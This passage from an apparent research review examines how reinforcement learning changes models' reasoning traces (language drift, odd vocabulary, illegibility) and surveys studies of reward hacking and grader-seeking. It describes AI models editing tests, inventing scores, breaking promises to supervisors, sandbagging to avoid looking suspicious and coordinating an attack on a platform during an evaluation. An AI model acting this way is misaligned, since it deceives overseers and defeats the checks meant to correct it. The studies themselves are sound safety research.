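The small drop in performance suggests that mixing languages may help a little. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed a GRPO run on a smaller distilled model, where the measured rate of mixing on English mathematics problems rose from 25% to 100%. Among answers to the same problem, those with mixed languages earned more reward on average, so GRPO reinforced them. However, a longer answer has more chances both to reach the solution and to include a foreign word, so the mixing itself may not have helped. *x1* (2026), which trained a model to choose its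 reasoning language, found only a small correlation between mixing and improvement. On a multilingual version of the AIME, answers with more mixing than before showed a net gain of 0.85%, compared with 0.11% for answers with less.

### Rewarding accuracy alone

Controlled studies disagree about whether rewarding accuracy alone makes a model stop reasoning in a language. In the most recent study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. The original model produced no mostly Greek traces on 5,156 Greek questions. After fine-tuning, 98.0% of its traces were at least 90% Greek. The researchers then trained it using GRPO with no KL penalty, rewarding correct answers, the requested format and finishing within the length limit, but not the use of Greek. The share of Greek traces ended at 98.2%, compared with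 98.1% in a control run with random rewards and 98.0% in a run with a language reward.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning traces fell from 83% to 0.3%, mostly between steps 100 and 250, while accuracy rose from 54% to 71%. Adding a reward for using Ukrainian kept the reasoning in that language, but accuracy rose less. When the same model was trained on Chinese or Japanese problems, at least 94% of the words in its traces stayed in the language of the problems. OLMo 2, a small model pretrained mainly on English, largely switched to English in all five languages tested.

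Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained two R1-distilled models on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They counted a response as consistent only if its reasoning and answer were both entirely in the language of the question. The averages over the five languages were:

| Reward | 1.5B consistency | 1.5B accuracy | 7B consistency | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
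| Before reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 19.2% | 14.1% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy plus a small language bonus | 0.0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy plus a strict language rule | 99.2% | 31.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Strict rule plus a reward for matching English reasoning | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |

In the table, the smaller model was 18 points less accurate with the strict rule than with the accuracy reward alone, although Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the repair as working without reducing accuracy. A second round of training raised accuracy to the 42.7% and 61.8% in the last row, but the accuracy-only models did not receive that extra training.

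The small bonus failed on the smaller model and mostly worked on the larger one, probably because using English helped the smaller model more. The bonus gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, so switching to English increased the expected reward only if it raised the success rate by more than about 11 points. The gap between the accuracy-only row and the strictest row available was 18 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. On the larger model, the bonus failed completely only in Korean, where the gap was 13 points and fewer than 1% of responses were consistent before reinforcement learning. In French, where the gap was 5 points, the bonus kept 99.5% of responses consistent.

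This also suggests why Greek survived. After fine-tuning, only about 2% of the traces were not mostly Greek, and by the formula above, a switch from that share is about 13 times slower than from an even mix. English also offered little advantage, since accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, which is within the noise, when Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave the model the same questions and changed only the language of its reasoning. Training was short, at 16,000 answers, and used a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes rare choices rarer. In the Ukrainian experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 was enough to keep 81% of the words Ukrainian, although accuracy fell from 70.9% to 65.6%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit their conclusion to the setup they tested, which was a single run per reward with a low-rank adapter on one family of models.

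Harder problems can restart the drift. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that a small Qwen model trained on grade-school problems in Korean still used 94% Korean words after 2,000 steps. When harder problems were added, the share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the harder MATH500 test rose from 27% to 47%. Long training runs tend to move towards harder problems, so a model may stop reasoning in a language that it kept through a short run on easy ones.

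Developers can prevent the switch, but doing so can lower accuracy. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that even small-scale training with a language reward reliably keeps traces in the language of the prompt, provided that the starting model sometimes uses that language. English reasoning still had a 6.6-point lead after multilingual training. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a language reward lowered accuracy most in languages with little training data. Starting each response with a fixed phrase in the desired language reduced accuracy less. This method kept responses entirely in the desired language for ten languages, though not for Swahili, and the model remained more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

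### Familiar words with odd meanings

The strangest published vocabulary comes from OpenAI's reasoning models. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects examples from o3. In a readable one, the model uses "watchers" to mean people who might inspect its work. A less readable one contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and continues in the same way.

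These words are common in o3's traces. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a 2026 LessWrong post, cites measurements from the study that published many of the traces. On GPQA science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in web text. The odd words were more common on these questions than in tests of scheming, so the unusual scenarios in those tests cannot be their main cause.

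Outcome-based training may not have caused the most extreme examples. One of that study's researchers reports in the same discussion that the long repetitions arose almost entirely during safety training, when OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on reasoning traces. Before that stage, o3's traces contained words with shifted meanings but far less repetition. The final model's worst traces are therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself, but the earlier checkpoints still show drift.

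Later OpenAI models vary in how far their reasoning drifts from ordinary language. The evaluation group METR published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that include some of o3's odd words. A commenter quotes the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI's published account of that model's testing. It reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more frequent when the reasoning fell into repetitive loops. The researcher who described o3's safety training says the traces of newer models in the GPT-5 family read much more like ordinary assistant text, and suspects that OpenAI trained them to.

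### Text that readers cannot follow

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) is the main attempt to measure unreadable reasoning across models, but it has run into a serious problem. It used GPT-4o to grade traces, with higher scores for less legible text. On difficult science questions, R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 averaged 4.30, Alibaba's QwQ averaged 3.78, and smaller models distilled from R1 averaged about 3.3.

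*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of the R1 experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. R1's average illegibility score fell to 2.28. None of the new traces scored 7 or higher, compared with 20% of the original ones, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. On questions where the original traces had averaged at least 7, the original answers were wrong 78% of the time and the new ones 48%. The first company was probably running a damaged version of the model.

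Jozdien found the repeat convincing and agreed that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. He said the grader had given some legible traces high scores because they were hard to follow. He thought the QwQ result was less sensitive to the choice of host but was not confident. The R1-Zero score needs a similar check before anyone compares it with R1's. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose scoring traces by how well weaker models can use them, which would depend less on a grader's judgment.

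Better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce gibberish comes from Meta's report on its coding model CWM, which a commenter quotes below 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer early in training. It could become more common again later, especially on long software engineering tasks, when some gibberish attempts succeeded and training reinforced them. A faulty hosting service cannot explain this, since Meta observed it during its own training. A short experiment might capture only the early decline in gibberish.

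### Models that stay readable

Heavy reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning traces unreadable. In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, one commenter describes the traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models as much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably received more reinforcement learning. The same commenter finds even R1-Zero easier to read than o3, although DeepSeek itself complained that R1-Zero was hard to read.

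Other participants reply that developers may have trained the traces to be readable. R1's developers did. According to the discussion, Anthropic rewarded Claude's reasoning directly until Claude 4.5, and later models still learned from traces that earlier ones had written. Claude's readable reasoning therefore does not show what rewarding answers alone would produce. Outsiders do not know what pressure developers applied to the traces of most other models.

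R1-Zero is a more informative case because DeepSeek trained it at large scale without example traces or a language reward. Its traces mixed languages, so drift can occur in such a run, but it did not develop anything like o3's vocabulary. The amount of reinforcement learning alone therefore does not determine how strange a model's traces become.

### Shorthand, residue or unstable training

Three of the explanations for strange traces make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed the text or the training. (1a3orn lists others, including deliberate concealment and filler that helps a model to break out of a repetitive line of thought.)

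If the odd text is efficient shorthand, it should express the same reasoning in fewer tokens, and removing it should sharply reduce accuracy. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* examines token counts in DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalized long answers. On logic puzzles about the order of events, the model's traces became terser as they went on, dropping verbs and spaces and shortening the animal names that labelled the events. But "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but only 89 with the words written out.

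The shorthand looks more like an imitation of people's hurried notes than an efficient code the model invented. In one trace, the model wrote a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when typing Chinese phonetically, but a model inventing an efficient code would have no reason to make it. These examples come from one model and mostly from one kind of puzzle, so they don't rule out useful shorthand elsewhere.

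The odd text might instead be residue, words that happened to accompany successful reasoning and that the reward never removed. If so, cutting them should barely lower accuracy. But cutting also leaves the model to continue from text unlike its own, which could lower accuracy even if the missing words did nothing. A fairer test would compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from cutting equally long readable passages, and would also replace the odd words with plain equivalents. If the model does as well with the plain equivalents, it needed the meaning of the odd words but not the strange wording.

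Jozdien expects removal to cause a small loss. His paper also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions the more legible answers did better or worse. This is roughly what residue would produce, but it doesn't show that illegible text is useless, since a model could use it and still do equally well with readable text.

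In a related test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos penalized repeated text. The original Qwen model lost only 0.4 points of accuracy, but a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek lost 9.7. They conclude that the fine-tuned model's repetitions were part of its reasoning. The penalty also discourages repeating numbers and names that a solution needs, so some of the loss may be unrelated to repetitive loops. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that text contributes nothing just because it looks useless.

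Unstable training is the most likely explanation when strange text comes with failures, such as endless loops and wrong answers. Researchers could test this by restarting from the same checkpoint with another random seed, a lower learning rate or a corrected loss. If the strange text disappears and the reward stays as high, the reward did not depend on that text. The *DAPO* runs, in which a poorly weighted loss failed to suppress gibberish in long answers, are consistent with unstable training. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's repetitive loops are too, though nobody has published a restart test for that model.

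The evidence favours different explanations for different cases. Switching to English can help a model that reasons better in English. DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations seem to come from human notes, and Meta's late increase in gibberish is consistent with residue. The published evidence does not settle which explanation applies to o3's private vocabulary before safety training.

### Wording, concepts and aims

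A trace can depart from the expected wording while the concepts behind it survive. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that training on Chinese problems pushed one model's reasoning into English, and that the model then solved more problems correctly in both languages. English was the language best represented in its pretraining, so the prior helped cause the drift. DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations are also unlikely in edited prose but ordinary in private notes. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that unreadable traces count against the idea that reinforcement learning only selects among human-like personas, but that argument is stronger for gibberish than for switching languages or abbreviating, which bilingual people and note-takers also do.

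A reasoning trace can be readable even when the model's aims are not the intended ones. In the o3 trace that mentions "watchers", the model considers making deliberately poor predictions and writes that "we also want to appear plausible to watchers". The grammar is loose and one word is slightly odd, but anyone who reads English can follow the plan.

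## Reward hacking and reward-seeking as training grows

A single readable trace can show that a model is thinking about its grader, but it is weak evidence about whether longer training makes such thinking more common. Researchers therefore count reward hacks in models with different amounts or kinds of reinforcement learning. They also change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes too.

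### How a hack takes hold

A policy has to sample a hack before the reward can reinforce it. How long that takes depends largely on how likely the starting model is to hack, and longer runs can find rarer hacks.

How strongly GRPO first reinforces a hack depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose it samples eight answers to a problem that is too hard for the model. Seven fail, and one passes because it edits the tests. The hack gets an advantage of +2.65. If six honest answers had also passed, the hack would have received only +0.38, the same as each of them. Hacks therefore get their strongest reinforcement on problems the model can't solve properly.

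Hacking then grows faster as it becomes more common. In the idealized dynamics used earlier for switching between languages, if a hack always succeeds and everything else fails, its log odds rise at a rate of $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current probability. They rise about a hundred times faster when $p$ is 1% than when it is 0.01%. Anything that raises the hack's probability before reinforcement learning can therefore determine whether a run of a given length ends in hacking.

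### Seeding a hack with imitation data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the starting rate in a small programming environment. The model has to combine numbers into a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, returns both, and is rewarded if the test passes. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The researchers can check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know exactly which successes are hacks.

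Eight Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with GRPO. Each run made five passes through at most 4,000 puzzles, with eight answers per puzzle, for a maximum of 160,000 answers per run. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is common practice. About 1.2% of the solutions (about 190) were hacks that o4-mini had used when it couldn't find an answer. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but most learned to within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training and over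 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

A control run shows that the hacks in the fine-tuning data caused the hacking during reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed them before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

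The examples may also have determined which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the target instead. These are different models, so the examples may not be the only reason their hacks differed.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning set always had 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at all three levels. The 5% set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the large set after which the same model hacked less than 20% of the time, so the proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set, although it had reached about 60% without fine-tuning. One explanation is that the honest examples taught it to solve more puzzles, so honest solutions competed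 more with the hack.

The environment makes hacking unusually easy and comes close to encouraging it. Its prompt tells the model to return edited versions of both files and that it will earn a reward only if the test passes. Even so, six of the eight models never hacked without examples. Reinforcement learning on a flawed reward therefore doesn't always produce hacking, at least in runs this short. The hacks in the fine-tuning data came from a reasoning model, so hacking that one model learns in training can be passed to another before the second begins reinforcement learning.

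The trained models also cheated on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the tests and asked a language model to judge whether each passing solution was a hack. Over all of training, the share of hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models mostly wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code, a trick they had not learned from the puzzles. So they had learned something broader than one exploit, although the judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

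### The same model with two verifiers

Some loopholes do not involve tampering. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied logic tasks in which a model reads descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones travel east. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. The ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a bare list of the eastbound trains also passes. A stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before checking, so the list fails while the red-car rule still works.

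Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, one with an ordinary verifier and the other with a stricter one. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

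The two runs had the same starting model, tasks and length, so the difference in reward probably caused the problem, though there was only one run of each kind. The result fits the worry about long training raised at the start, since a flaw in the reward can take hundreds of steps to show. The first run showed no sign of the problem at step 200, and the second run, which trained for just as long against a sound verifier, didn't develop it.

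They also tested released models on 1,000 of these tasks. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning, took 13. If both models had the same shortcut rate, all 13 shortcuts would come from a single model only about once in 4,000 times. The increase is probably real but small.

The other comparisons between released models are harder to interpret because model size and reasoning effort also affect the number of shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's Ministral models, which they class as trained without RLVR, took no shortcuts. GPT-5 took four, GPT-5 nano took 368, and GPT-5 mini went from none at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort.

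### Exploits across companies and between siblings

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, with realistic shortcuts available. In one task, a model had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a metadata file that already listed them and copied the list. In another, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the model, and submitted made-up scores with an empty model file.

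The table shows the exploit rates of ten of the models. The harder tasks required more work but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
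| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Across companies, exploit rates were highest in the models that Thaman classes as dominated by reinforcement learning. But the companies don't disclose enough about training to confirm which models relied on it more. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as leaning more towards reinforcement learning than Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet 4.5 is newer and may well have received more of it. If so, the two Anthropic models are evidence against the trend. The models also differ in pretraining, size and safety training. The automatic classifier counts any read of the metadata folder as an exploit, even though the prompt doesn't forbid it, so a model that explores more files is more likely to be flagged.

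The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero is better controlled because both started from the same base model. R1-Zero hacked at a higher rate in all four families of tasks. Architecture and pretraining can't explain that gap, but other differences in post-training could. V3, unlike R1-Zero, had supervised training on how to respond to instructions, so the gap might reflect restraint that V3 gained as well as hacking that R1-Zero learned. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational. Testing several checkpoints from R1-Zero's training run would help separate these effects.

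The exact rates also call for caution. The paper describes at most 95 scored runs per model in each family of tasks, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least 1%. But the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8% in every family, so they can't be simple proportions of those runs. This discrepancy is too small to explain the 13-point gap, but small differences between models mean little.

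Where the models showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually about efficiency. R1-Zero's stated reason for inventing scores was that it needed to produce a valid submission in limited time. Such a trace shows that the model had identified what the checker tested for, but not whether it was aiming for a high score or just trying to finish the job.

### Changing beliefs about the grader

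*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking more directly. If a model is reward-seeking, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change what it does. The paper avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models often recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

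They therefore changed the beliefs through training, as follows:

1. They chose a feature of Python code with two acceptable options, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's grader prefers one option. They generated a matching set in which another authority prefers the opposite.
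3. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on both sets, using ordinary next-token prediction. The documents described what the authorities wanted and never how AI models behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate the behaviour.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the feature.

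The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. An earlier version of the test had only one authority, and it failed because the models transferred the preference to other authorities. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

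Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that use the feature when the model believes that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and let $p_2$ be the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in log odds:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Suppose a model uses double quotes in 80% of its answers when it believes the grader wants them and users don't, and in 30% when the preferences are reversed. The gap is 50 percentage points, or about 2.2 in log odds. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over users'. Log odds make it easier to average gaps across features that start from very different rates.

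### The gap across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues used this method for the o3 result mentioned at the start, in which checkpoints without safety training increasingly sided with the grader while their deference to other authorities stayed comparatively flat. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

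On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, with an estimated probability of an increase above 99.9% in each case. The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma, where the change for some pairs was uncertain or slightly negative.

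The increase might occur because later checkpoints recall the documents better. The flat gaps between the other authorities only partly rule this out, because better recall would widen an existing gap in favour of the grader but leave the gap near zero for a pair that the model treats equally. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explains the increase.

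They also used the method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
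|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log odds. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty. In one trace from the other condition, it recalled that the leadership treated any lie as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

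The late checkpoint's rate was close to 87% before it had read any documents, so telling the model that the grader wanted the task finished changed little, perhaps because it already assumed this. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they drew the model's attention to honesty. Comparing the two columns is therefore more informative than looking at either alone. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

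### Testing the method on known cases

There is no independent measure of how much o3 tries to please its grader, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose aims they had some reason to know. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had already leaned that way, so a change in the gap is better evidence than its absolute size.

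Another check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to edit the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's choice between two ways of building lists followed the grader. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests. Redwood's own impression from training the two models was also that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the hacking more strongly. (Kimi's absolute scores are hard to compare with those of OpenAI's models, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company.)

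Højmark and colleagues use this result both to validate the method and to suggest that training on hacks makes models more reward-seeking in general. The result can't fully support both claims, because the validation assumes that models trained to hack are more reward-seeking. The three versions trained to please a known authority provide separate support for the method, so the second claim is plausible.

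The evidence for growth over training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so if it found no gap in a new model, a poor set of documents could be the cause. A positive result doesn't identify the final motive, because the definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes further possibilities, such as a model that wants each of its actions reinforced or one that wants to be deployed whatever its reward. Such models might also follow the grader in this test but could behave differently once the grader is gone.

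### Grader awareness in deployed model families

Højmark and colleagues summarize related evidence from several Anthropic system cards. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adapted their answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Counting explicit remarks in reasoning traces would miss these episodes.

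Simple classifiers trained on Claude Fable 5's internal activity could distinguish environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. This distinction became stronger over training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation to earn reward at least some of the time.

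That doesn't always make the model a reward-seeker. A student who knows what an examiner looks for may still want to learn the subject, and an accurate idea of the grader can help a model interpret a vague instruction. Højmark and colleagues say these results concern awareness and are consistent with their trend, but don't directly measure reward-seeking. An incident with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to explain innocently. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

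Agents can also target a scorer in large groups. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents worked for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats. Hacking can therefore involve long, organized effort, but the investigation did not compare these agents with versions that had received less reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

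### Harder tasks and more capable models

More training usually comes with harder tasks, and models hack more on hard tasks even when their weights stay the same. All 13 models in Thaman's study had higher exploit rates on the harder versions of the tasks. Exploits also rose sharply in chains of five tasks, where the model first reached a step whose result it couldn't check for itself. In tests by Helff and colleagues, models took about 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the tasks and about 460 on the harder half, though GPT-5 nano accounted for most of the total.

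*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in science and mathematics. Models bypassed the intended reasoning in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The paper defines hacks broadly. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their product. It estimated their size and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Since a number has only one prime factorization, this proves the answer correct, and many people would accept the method. But even if some of the labels are too strict, the increase with difficulty is large.

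Difficulty can therefore explain part of the association between reinforcement learning and hacking in released models. But it doesn't explain the two Olmo runs, which used the same tasks. It also doesn't explain why o3 became more likely to use the quotation marks that the grader rewarded, since both kinds are equally easy to type.

Greater capability is a weaker explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of Thaman's standard tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the less capable GPT-5 nano. A stronger model can find more hacks, but it can also complete more tasks without them. Capability may matter more for reward-seeking, because a model has to understand its situation before it can form accurate beliefs about a grader.

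### Cheating in the pretrained prior

Human text contains many descriptions of people gaming exams and inspections, so a model could learn the idea of a hack before it receives any reward. Two of the eight models in Countdown-Code learned to hack without any demonstrations, so at least those two could find the necessary behaviour on their own.

If hacks come from the pretrained prior, reinforcement learning has made one part of that prior much more common, and the hacks are not evidence that it has destroyed the rest. Hacking then resembles the narrowing found by repeated sampling, except that training selects behaviour the developers don't want.

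Pretraining can explain why a model has a concept of graders, but it can't alone explain the trend in o3, because all four checkpoints came from the same pretrained model. The increase in sensitivity to the grader must have come from something that happened between the checkpoints, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. The Countdown-Code results show that a behaviour can be almost absent from the starting model's answers and still dominate a few hundred steps later, so testing a model only before reinforcement learning is a poor guide to what it will do afterwards.

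### Better graders

Developers can often prevent hacking by improving the reward. The stricter logic verifier eliminated the gap. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three reductions kept hacking below 20% in their most susceptible model while it continued to get better at the puzzles. A hack still earned more than a failure, but the reductions presumably worked because an honest solution now earned more than either. Telling the model in the prompt not to change the test also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version of this instruction reduced the share of solved puzzles to zero.

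Such penalties require a reliable way to detect hacks. In Countdown-Code, a simple comparison reveals every hack because each one changes one of two files. An invented experimental result or a subtly incomplete program is much harder to detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the general problem to graders compressing everything people care about into one score, so that a sound argument and a fabricated one can receive the same reward. The paper also argues that models and graders adapt to each other, which can leave shared blind spots in place.

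Thaman reduced exploits by restricting file access, checking intermediate steps and protecting the scoring code. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). These changes applied only during testing, so they removed opportunities to hack without altering the models, which could still take shortcuts in a less protected environment.

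Improving the grader may also reduce reward-seeking less than it reduces hacking. As in the coin game, a reward can't separate two aims that lead to the same behaviour. Better grading removes the extra reward for hacks, but it doesn't undo a model's learned tendency to follow the grader. That tendency could also develop under accurate grading if knowing what the grader checks helps a model on many tasks.

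Developers don't expect to close every loophole. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking during reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It said it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour and was expanding its alignment training.

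## Whether personas and values instilled earlier survive

Developers also try to prevent bad motives by giving a model good values, either through training text before reinforcement learning or through rewards during it. Values instilled early help only if they survive later training. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, partly because they disagree about what post-training produces.

### The assistant as a character

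The most developed case for survival is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic. It argues that a base model learns personas because predicting what a person will write next requires some representation of that person's beliefs and aims. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

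This account predicts how the effects of training will spread. Each training example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. In a well-known result called emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code doesn't require such desires, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to have them.

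The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 1% to its being a cheat. Suppose also that the programmer would special-case a test one time in a thousand, and the cheat one time in ten. One example of special-casing then multiplies the odds of the cheat by 100, raising its probability to about 50%. A correct proof, which either character might write, leaves the probability near 1%. If training worked this way, a long run with sound rewards would change the Assistant's character little, while a few rewarded hacks could change it a lot.

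### Evidence from inside the network

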